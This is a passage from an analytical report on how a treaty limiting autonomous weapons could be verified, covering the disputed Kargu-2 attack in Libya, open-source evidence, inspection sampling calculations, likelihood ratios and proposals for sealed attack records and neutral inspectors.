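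*Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is a good example of the whole procedure. The Panel's six experts investigated breaches of the UN arms embargo. In January 2020 the cargo ship *Single Eagle* left Turkey, declaring Algiers as its destination, but turned towards Tripoli 53 nautical miles off the Libyan coast. Its tracking signal then stopped for more than two days, about 28 hours longer than the distance it covered would explain. On 16 January people posted pictures of lorries carrying armoured vehicles of a type new to Libya. The Panel matched the background of these pictures to the gates of Tripoli port and identified one vehicle as a Korkut, a Turkish anti-aircraft gun. A fuel delivery note of the same date, from a confidential source, confirmed that the ship had been in Tripoli.

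The tracking data, the pictures and the fuel note came from separate sources, so one person could not easily have faked all three. But the claim was about a delivery, and anyone with a phone can photograph an anti-aircraft gun on a lorry. Open sources seldom provide this kind of evidence for claims about software.

### What each kind of source can show

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
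| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement notice | Functions an army asked for, such as attacking after the radio link fails | The supplier may not have delivered them |
| Budget | How much a state spends on a programme | Vague headings and secret funds |
| Patent | A method of selecting targets that a company has worked out | Many patented ideas never become products |
| Job advertisement | Skills a company needs, such as labelling pictures of vehicles | The same skills may serve navigation or civilian products |
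| Company brochure | What the maker wants buyers to believe | Exaggeration |
| Trade show | The hardware, and sales staff's answers to questions | The model on display may be empty |
| Military doctrine | When troops may let a weapon choose its targets | Often secret, and troops may ignore it |
| Export record | Who received the weapon and when | Rarely covers the software |
| Satellite image | Test ranges, practice targets and launch sites | Cannot show who or what chose a target |
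| Combat video | The approach, the target and sometimes the operator's screen | Editing and staging |

Most of these sources concern what a weapon can do, so they are more useful under the Geneva experts' reading, which bases a system's legal status on its capability. Suppose an army invites bids for a drone that can find vehicles after losing its link, the winning company hires people to label thermal images of lorries, and a training manual includes instructions for drawing a search area on a map. Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation, but together they would justify an inspection.

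Kallenborn points out that an army also has to fit an autonomous weapon into its training, organisation and doctrine, which creates more documents. He adds that these documents are useful only as far as the state is open about them.

Combat video is the main public source on individual attacks. It can contain evidence about reaction times and about a drone's data link. If an army publishes onboard video from a one-way attack drone that exploded, the drone must have transmitted that video in flight, so its link worked at least until the last frame. An operator could therefore have been watching, although the link might have carried video but no commands.

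### Would a test programme give a state away?

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state could not easily hide the testing of powerful autonomous weapons. They worried most about weapons able to destroy an enemy's major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms. Their argument relies partly on satellite images, but also on the fact that a large programme employs many people, any of whom might talk. Gubrud and Altmann expect secrecy to be especially difficult once a treaty and public norms forbid the work, and they would legally require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report violations.

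How much testing a state needs depends on how reliable the weapon has to be. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that its drone picks a wrong target in fewer than 1% of attacks. Even if the drone makes no mistakes in testing, the army needs n test attacks, where:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

An army would have to repeat its drone tests in snow, at dusk, in smoke and against each new type of camouflage, so a careful one might fly several thousand. It would be hard to hide that many tests of large jet-powered drones or of swarms of hundreds.

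Gubrud and Altmann's argument is much weaker for cheap quadcopters. Several thousand test flights are few for an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones, and from above they look like operator training. Engineers can also test recognition software on recorded video without flying at all. Some users won't run these tests. In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) expects the earliest adopters to be those willing to try highly imperfect weapons with little concern for the harm they cause. They can test in combat instead. The argument therefore holds best for expensive weapons in careful armies, which may be the least likely to break a treaty.

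### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In paragraph 63 of its report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

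The wording does not establish whether any drone attacked without an operator. Because of the "or", the first sentence would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack. A drone that does not require a data link may still have one that an operator is using. The Panel also gave no date, place or number of casualties for any attack by a Kargu-2. Some press accounts date the attack to March 2020, but 27 March is when the Libyan prime minister announced the offensive.

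#### The evidence

The Panel cites the sources for its whole account of how the fighting developed in a single footnote, which lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader can't tell which of these, if any, supports the sentence about programming.

There is better evidence that the drone was in Libya. The Panel lists the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey transferred in breach of the embargo, and gives 27 May 2020 as the date it was identified. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions that remnants of one were found there. But remnants show only that the drone was present, unless someone recovers its memory.

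The Panel may have had stronger evidence than it published. Its rules allowed it to use social media only with independent corroboration, and it held back material that might endanger sources, storing it in secure UN archives. However, it listed the drone mainly to establish who had broken the embargo, which did not depend on who or what had chosen the targets.

#### The denials

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, rejected the claim. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, and that humans also control the flight to the target. He conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times,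 which cites Nikkei Asia.

Both men had an interest in denying it. Demir also described the procedures of Turkish forces, but Live Science notes that it isn't clear who launched the drones. The Panel had written to Demir's agency twice since October 2019 and had received no reply to either letter by the time it reported. It does not say what the letters were about.

STM's advertising, however, suggests that its drone could attack autonomously. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students by Rešlová, reproduces an article from The Verge that quotes the company on "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against targets including people. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM advertised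 the function to sell drones and denied it to avoid blame, so neither statement is strong evidence.

#### How the press reported it

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but the story spread only in late May, after articles by Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling. Kallenborn wrote that *if* an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case.

Other accounts were less careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". Aviation Week's headline, *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, presented a capability as something that had happened. The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* said the UN report described swarm attacks, but the report's two paragraphs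 on these weapons do not mention them. By contrast, The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the UN report did not say whether there were any casualties, and Connecticut Public (2021) noted that it did not explicitly say the weapon had killed anyone.

Such articles all go back to the same passage, so a reader who found a dozen of them might wrongly think the claim was well supported. The Berkeley Protocol calls this circular reporting.

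#### Why the record does not settle it

At least three accounts fit the Panel's wording. The drone may have searched for and chosen a target on its own. An operator may have marked a lorry and left the drone to follow it without a link to the operator. Or an operator may have flown the drone manually the whole time. The second and third accounts also fit the denials. UNIDIR considers the second account and compares such a drone to a heat-seeking missile. It adds that people watching from the ground could hardly have known whether the drones had a link.

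The experts also disagreed about how to read the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drone used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He noted that rockets and howitzers had hit the same troops, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn took a similar position in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), saying it remained unknown whether an operator had chosen to use the autonomous mode against people.

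Graded claim by claim, the public evidence looks like this:

| Claim | Best public evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Kargu-2 was in Libya | Remnants and the Panel's list of transfers | High |
| It could attack without an operator | STM's advertising and Demir's concession | Moderate |
| It attacked Haftar's forces | The Panel's statement, with unnamed sources | Moderate |
| It chose its own target in an attack | The Panel's ambiguous wording | Low |
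| An autonomous attack killed someone | None | Unknown |

A flight log from a recovered drone or a recording from the control station could confirm or refute the fourth claim, but nobody appears to have published either. If the Geneva understanding had been legally binding, investigators might have had a case based on the second claim, without having to establish what happened in any attack.

### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

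The public evidence is stronger for the Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a Ukrainian petrol station in July 2026. That claim concerns one attack with a known date, place and death toll. Nvidia also identified the modules in two other Molniyas, which gave the claim some support from outside the Ukrainian government.

On the same scale, confidence is high that some Molniyas carry a computer fast enough to recognise targets, moderate that their software chooses targets, and lower that it did so in the fatal attack. A stored flight plan with the petrol station's coordinates would refute this last claim, as would a fibre connector with a used spool.

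Ukraine could make its case much stronger by publishing a hash of the copied memory and giving the copy to laboratories in two countries that supply neither army. Most of the secrets in those files are Russian, so Ukraine would lose less by sharing them than an owner would. Sharing them would still reveal how much Ukraine had recovered, and Russian engineers might then encrypt the next version.

### Exaggerated, hidden and fabricated evidence

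According to UNIDIR, a defence contractor's claims about AI are often about as credible as a hostile state's denials. An investigator can treat a brochure as a lead and then look for a buyer's acceptance test or an independent demonstration. Companies now advertise autonomy because it is legal and attracts customers, but they would delete that material under a treaty ban, so investigators should archive it now.

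States can also hide physical activity. In Libya, people unloading weapons worked at night or stopped during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the port in daylight. They stacked containers to block the view, and both sides suppressed social media posts. Operators of a test range could use similar methods.

A company can mislead viewers by drawing detection boxes on ordinary footage after the flight, or by presenting a drone flown by a hidden pilot as autonomous. A hostile state can put a false caption on a genuine video or generate a fake video with AI. The Berkeley Protocol recommends checking a file's metadata, such as its creation date, but warns that platforms often remove it. The Panel looked for distorted pixels in open-source images, which is a much weaker test now that AI can generate convincing video. Its rule that pictures of an attack must come from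 at least two unrelated sources remains more reliable. Faking a second camera angle, a crater in the right place and the original file from the person who filmed it is harder than faking a single video. But even a genuine video of a drone hitting a lorry doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target.

The evidence is also uneven. The protocol warns that people without phones, money or a good internet connection appear less often online, and advises searching in minority languages. Comparisons between states have a similar problem. If researchers found 40 autonomy projects in a country that publishes its defence budget and two in a country that does not, the difference might only reflect what each publishes. Recovered weapons allow a fairer comparison because the evidence they provide does not depend on the owner's openness, but investigators rarely get them outside a war.

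### Databases of weapons and incidents

Public databases differ in what they count. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a survey of several hundred military systems with some autonomous function. A system could qualify through autonomous navigation alone, and some were unarmed, so an entry was not necessarily a weapon that chose its own targets. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, keeps a list of weapons whose autonomous features it finds concerning.

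Other databases collect events. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event, and its title for the Libyan case says the drone was "allegedly" used. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could occur. The OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) classifies a Turkish newspaper story about exports as a hazard because the story described no specific harm. The entry also states as fact that the Kargu selects its own targets.

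An inspector can use these lists to find leads but should not count entries as violations. A database would be more useful for a treaty if it had separate fields for whether a weapon can navigate, recognise targets and fire without a human command. Each field would need a source and a confidence grade. Researchers could then correct one field without removing the weapon's entry.

### Monitoring by non-governmental groups

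The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has no permanent inspectorate. States report their own stockpiles and how many mines they have destroyed, and a non-governmental project checks these reports against other evidence. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines founded the project, now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, in 1998. It publishes yearly findings on each country's use, production, trade and stockpiles, and on casualties. Gubrud and Altmann regard it as in effect the treaty's verification mechanism and want a similar body for autonomous weapons, to fill gaps left by states and the treaty organisation.

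Violations of a landmine ban are easier to identify than violations of limits on autonomous weapons. A mine is illegal for every party to the ban, whatever its settings, and it stays in the ground, where a deminer can photograph it. A drone destroys itself, and its wreckage may look the same whether or not an operator chose the target. A monitor for autonomous weapons would therefore find few clear violations on its own. It could still track national laws, tenders, exports and reported attacks, and pass the strongest cases to inspectors with access to sealed records.

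Such a monitor would probably grow out of a campaign for a ban, as the landmine monitor did, and accused states would call it biased. It could answer them by publishing its sources and confidence grades, and by letting each state respond before publication, as the UN Panel usually did. It could also ask every government each year whether its drones can choose a new target after losing their communications link, and publish both the answers and the refusals.

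## Choosing how many devices to inspect and weighing the evidence

A treaty organisation could not take apart every drone in an army with a million of them, so it would have to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. It would also have to combine clues that prove little on their own, such as a missing receiver or an unusually fast attack.

### How many drones to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of a fleet is illegal, and an inspection recognises an illegal drone with probability d. The chance that n random inspections catch at least one illegal drone is:

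P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 5% of the drones are illegal and inspectors recognize every illegal drone they examine, inspecting 59 drones gives them a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they miss half of the illegal drones they examine, they need to inspect 119 for the same chance.

| Illegal share of the fleet | Inspections needed if d = 1 | Inspections needed if d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
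| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Fleet size hardly matters, so 59 inspections are enough for a thousand drones or a million. A very small fleet needs fewer, because inspectors don't examine the same drone twice. If five of 100 drones are illegal, 45 inspections are enough.

A real inspectorate could carry out inspections in these numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, runs about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. If inspectors checked 3,000 drones in one country and never missed a violation in a drone they checked, they would probably expose a violation involving one drone in a thousand.

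Inspectors can also deter cheating with a sample too small to give other states much confidence. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network. If inspectors examined a random tenth of the satellites and recognised a warhead 90% of the time, a state that had hidden five would face a 37% risk of discovery. A clean result would give other states only 43% assurance that no more than five warheads were in orbit, but Huber thinks the risk might be enough to deter a violator. Inspecting drones is easier because, by Nitze's standard, inspectors don't need to find a violation as small as five drones, whereas five hidden warheads would be a catastrophe.

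### What the formula leaves out

The detection probability d depends heavily on how much warning the owner gets. Baker notes that IAEA inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice. Nobody can hide a uranium enrichment plant in a day, but an army could restore the approved firmware on many of its drones. If it restored all of them, d would be close to zero and a larger sample would not help. Huber's scheme has a "hold-your-orbit" window between the notice and the inspection, when a satellite may not manoeuvre. A drone treaty could similarly forbid firmware changes from the moment of notice, and a circuit like RATA, which records when the program memory last changed, could show whether the owner had obeyed.

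The formula also assumes that inspectors pick drones independently from the whole fleet, but in practice they visit bases. Suppose a state has 100 bases and keeps all its illegal drones at five of them. Inspectors who visited ten bases and examined 100 drones at each would have examined 1,000 drones, with only a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 28 visits, the chance would be 81%. According to Baker, the American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties that used inspection quotas allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. A drone inspectorate with a similar quota should therefore visit as many bases as it can and examine fewer drones at each.

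States may not accept even that many. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

Inspectors with a small quota are more likely to find illegal drones if they concentrate on suspicious units, such as those that keep attacking moving targets through heavy jamming. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes using known characteristics to set the probability of inspecting each item. If a fifth of the drones in those units are illegal, 14 inspections there are about as likely to find one as 59 across the fleet. But an owner who worked out the pattern would move the illegal drones elsewhere, so every unit needs some chance of being inspected.

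### Drawing a sample of attack records

Random selection also works for the sealed records in Altmann's scheme, provided that neither the state nor the inspectors can influence the draw. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol for this. They designed it mainly for private sets of AI test questions, but attack records would fit it too:

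1. The state hashes every record and sends the list of hashes to several independent servers.
2. A few seconds later, a public network produces a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. That number determines which records the state must reveal.

The protocol needs only one honest server, as long as the random-number network is also sound, so rival states could each run a server. If ten of a state's 1,000 attacks were autonomous and the organisation drew 100 records, it would have a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. With 50 autonomous attacks, the chance would be above 99%.

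A state could try to cheat by registering several versions of the list and presenting only the one with the luckiest draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with five secret attempts, the state with ten autonomous attacks would escape detection 88% of the time instead of 35%. Their protocol therefore allows only one list under each agreed name, such as "attacks in March".

They also count an item as failed if its owner cannot reveal it. This rule is too strict for wartime, when shells destroy control stations and disks. A treaty could instead require states to declare lost records before each draw, so that no state could deliberately lose a record after it was drawn.

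### Drones that are not on the list

No sample can reveal a drone missing from the list. If a state declares 10,000 compliant drones and hides 1,000 autonomous ones in a warehouse, f is zero for the declared fleet, and inspectors could take apart all 10,000 and find no violation. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Baker gives the example of Iraq, which nearly made nuclear weapons at secret sites in the early 1990s while international inspectors concentrated on declared ones. Governments then negotiated an additional agreement that lets the IAEA visit almost any location in states that accept it.

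Harack and colleagues suggest tracking a scarce input, AI chips, to limit how large a hidden programme could be. The more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret use. This could work for large data centres, which need thousands of specialised chips, but hardly for drones that can carry out an attack with a Raspberry Pi.

Wrecks are more useful, because the owner does not choose which drones the enemy recovers. If a treaty required a list of serial numbers, investigators could check recovered drones against it. If they checked 59 wrecks and all were on the list, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the drones in combat were unlisted. This assumes that unlisted drones leave recognisable wreckage as often as listed ones, and an owner could prevent that by fitting unlisted drones with a larger self-destruct charge. The check also does not cover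 drones still in storage.

### Combining clues with likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* compares how often a clue appears under two explanations. Suppose half of autonomous drones have no radio receiver, compared with one in twenty drones whose targets a human chooses. A missing receiver is then ten times as likely on an autonomous drone, so its ratio is 10. An inspector can combine clues by multiplying:

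odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is the ratio for one clue. A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. In this example all the numbers are invented, because nobody appears to have published real ones for armed drones:

| Clue | Among autonomous drones | Among human-controlled drones | Ratio | Probability of autonomy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | | 10% |
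| AI chip | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| No radio receiver | 50% | 5% | 10 | 63% |
| Very fast reactions | 20% | 5% | 4 | 87% |

The three ratios multiply to 60, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 6.7, a probability of 87%. The AI chip adds very little evidence because many human-controlled drones have one too.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. A drone flying to coordinates entered before launch needs no receiver. If a lorry pulls up at those coordinates just before the drone arrives, the attack also looks like a very fast reaction. One innocent explanation accounts for both clues, so an inspector who already knows that the receiver is missing learns less from the speed of the attack. If the ratio for speed falls from 4 to 1.5, the result falls to 71%.

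Someone may also have planted a clue. An owner who wanted to discredit the inspectors could remove the receivers from some harmless drones, let the enemy recover them and then disprove the accusation. If the owner did this to a fifth of all the drones that had receivers, 60% of autonomous drones and 24% of human-controlled ones would lack a receiver. The ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5.

| Assumption | Probability of autonomy |
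| --- | --- |
| All clues independent and genuine | 87% |
| Missing receiver and fast reaction may share a cause | 71% |
| Owner may have removed the receiver | 63% |
| Both problems at once | 38% |

A captor could remove a receiver as well, and an owner could fit dummy receivers to autonomous drones to make them look innocent.

States will also disagree about the starting suspicion. With the original ratios, an ally who began at 2% would end at 55%, while an enemy who began at 50% would end at 98%, without either making a mistake. A treaty organisation would do better to publish its ratios and the reasons for them than a single verdict, because governments that disagree about how much to trust the owner might still agree on how often human-controlled drones lack receivers.

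Physical measurements can give much larger ratios. Huber's simulated detector recognises a warhead 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for one satellite in a thousand, so an alarm has a ratio of 900. But if one of the 7,852 satellites carried a warhead, an alarm would have only about a 10% chance of being right, for the same reason that most alarms from an emissions sensor could be false. Huber therefore follows each alarm with a closer inspection using a different kind of radiation.

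### From remote signs to sealed records

Baker recommends using cheap methods with many false alarms to find suspects, and expensive, reliable ones to resolve the suspicion. For drones, the sequence could be:

1. **Remote signs.** Radio monitoring, combat video or a tip from an intelligence agency suggests that a drone attacked without an operator.
2. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the unit, collect the hashes from its sealed recorders, and check the firmware of some of its drones.
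3. **Request for records.** The organisation asks for the original recordings of the suspicious attack and compares them with the hashes.

The inspection should happen quickly, before the owner can change the firmware. The records can wait because the hashes protect them. They are also the most sensitive material, so it makes sense to request them only if the inspection is inconclusive.

A valid record could change the conclusion much more than a missing one. Suppose a state can produce a valid record for 70% of the attacks that a human ordered, having lost the other records in the fighting, and can forge one for 5% of autonomous attacks. If the probability of autonomy starts at 87%, a valid record would reduce it to 32%, while a missing one would raise it only to 95%.

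Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member with a concern can start by asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from the suspected state. The council must forward the request within 24 hours, and the state has up to ten days to reply. Ten days would be ample time to replace the software on every drone in a unit, so a drone treaty would have to pair the request with a freeze on firmware changes or delay it until after the first visit.

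### Who may demand an inspection

Under the same convention, any member may demand a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a place of its choosing in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with a three-quarters majority. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations.

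Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which Russia protected, is an example. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. This problem would arise more often with autonomous weapons, because several of the states most likely to build them are great powers themselves.

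Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers for a general AI treaty, so that an anomaly in computing activity would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. They would monitor power use and chip sales, which reveal little about a drone's software, so a weapons treaty would need other triggers. An inspection could start when a recovered drone is missing from the list, or when more than a certain share of a unit's attacks lack a matching order.

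An enemy could set off the second trigger on purpose by jamming the links that carry the records. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) warn in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that, under continuous software monitoring, if a state improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the alert could lead others to assume that it had broken the treaty. Automatic triggers should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a declared violation. Random visits avoid both problems because they require no accusation and imply no suspicion.

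### What past treaties suggest

The argument about patrons comes from a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre organised in April 2026, where teams analysed the centre's database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues also found that the number of parties was the best predictor of who does the inspecting. This supports Altmann's preference for an international organisation, since hundreds of states could hardly arrange to inspect one another.

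*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines six features, including how many mechanisms a treaty has, how deeply inspectors can look, and whether inspections start automatically.

| Agreement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
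| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet the convention against them has no inspection system. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had the same reasons to demand strict inspections and the same ability to carry them out.

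The scores describe what treaties provide for, not how often inspectors caught violations. The researchers chose the weights and gave depth of access one of the two highest weights, so their conclusion that access and automatic triggers matter most follows partly from that choice. The pattern is still discouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because such a treaty would have many members with very unequal armies, and deep access to software is what those armies least want to give.

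### The disagreement over feasibility

Harack and colleagues give the most pessimistic of the recent assessments. Five years of serious effort would raise their rating for verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited", whereas rules for data-centre computing would go from unverifiable to verifiable. They think money and engineering would help much less with weapons because the main obstacle is secrecy.

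Altmann is equally pessimistic about inspecting drones in advance, but thinks inspectors can check attacks afterwards "with an adequate degree of certainty". Lamberth and Scharre see several possible ways to verify limits, including intrusive inspections and limits on features that anyone can see. But they consider inspections a weak option until someone finds a way to deal with rapid software updates.

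| | What inspectors would check | What states would have to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harack and colleagues | How an AI-enabled weapon works or behaves, in detail | Access to designs, models or attack data |
| Altmann | Whether a human controlled each attack | Sealed recorders, and release of the records months later |
| Lamberth and Scharre, inspections | Whether the software follows the rules | Outsiders examining the software |
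| Lamberth and Scharre, visible limits | Size, weight, range or payload | Losing permitted weapons along with forbidden ones |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether political will counts in judging a verification method. Harack and colleagues concede that keeping secure logs of attacks needs no speculative technology, only some changes to how data move, but they doubt whether states would let anyone examine the logs. They include political will in their ratings, and deliberately assume that states will use AI for their most secret work. Altmann also calls political will the main problem, but he treats it as separate from whether verification is possible. He would therefore count a method that works but that no army would accept as a success, while Harack and colleagues would rate it close to a failure.

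They also differ over how much certainty states need. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand more certainty when a secret violation would put them in greater danger. They note that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because the great powers did not fear covert cheating. Altmann's scheme can detect large-scale cheating if states cooperate. If a state carried out 200 autonomous attacks in a year and the organisation examined a random 2% of all records, it would have a 98% chance of selecting at least one of those attacks. But this might not prove a violation, because the state could report the record as lost or never have recorded the attack.

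Altmann's case is therefore fairly convincing for large drones that return to base, because an army can register them and already records them. Harack and colleagues' pessimism looks justified for cheap one-way drones, because the recorder is destroyed with the drone and a workshop can build more in secret.

Limits on visible features avoid the secrecy problem. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties did something similar when they restricted whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. But Lamberth and Scharre also observe that arms control works best for weapons with little military value. Since they published the proposal in 2023, small armed drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, so this kind of ban would be very hard to negotiate, even though it would be easy to check.

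Their other suggestion, restricting access to computing hardware, is much better suited to limiting the training of large models than to limiting drones. They point out that running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, and an armed drone needs only a small model.

### Neutral inspectors

If secrecy is the main obstacle, inspectors could come from a state or institution that is not a rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Neutrality does less to protect secrets, because an owner cannot be sure that a neutral inspector will never pass on what it has learned. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would reach foreign governments.

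Strict procedures reduce the risk. Under START I, the host escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment, as Baker describes. Inspectors of drones could work the same way, reading code on the owner's computer and leaving with only a hash and a signed conclusion.

A neutral body would also need people who understand the code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Checking a short checkpoint program takes ordinary embedded-software skills, so this pay gap would be less of a problem there than in examining a whole recognition system.

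### Tests that answer only yes or no

The other response, which Harack and colleagues prefer, is to have a machine check the secret information and show inspectors only whether the weapon passed. The machine would stand in a facility that both sides have checked. For a sealed attack record, it could check whether a signed order came before the launch and whether the order's target matched the one attacked, then display "yes" or "no". Lamberth and Scharre likewise hope that such methods could one day verify a program's behaviour without revealing the program. Nobody appears to have built a system like this for weapons.

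One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty can distinguish about a million possibilities. If an enemy could choose the test pictures for a recognition model, it could submit the same lorry in different camouflage until the answer changed, and would then know how to paint its lorries. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of questions and agree beforehand who could choose them. However, if the owner knew the exact pictures in advance, it could prepare a model to pass. To prevent this, the inspectors could give the owner a hash of the pictures before the owner submits the model, and load the pictures into the machine only afterwards. The hash would prove that nobody had adjusted the pictures to the model.

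The method also suits some rules better than others. A computer can compare the time of an order with the time of a launch, but a person has to watch the recording to judge whether an operator looked at the screen long enough to exercise real control.

A "no" is also hard to interpret. It could mean an autonomous attack, a damaged file or a clock that was half a second slow, and someone would have to look at the data to find out which. The owner would then have to either reveal the secrets that the machine was there to protect or leave the accusation unanswered.
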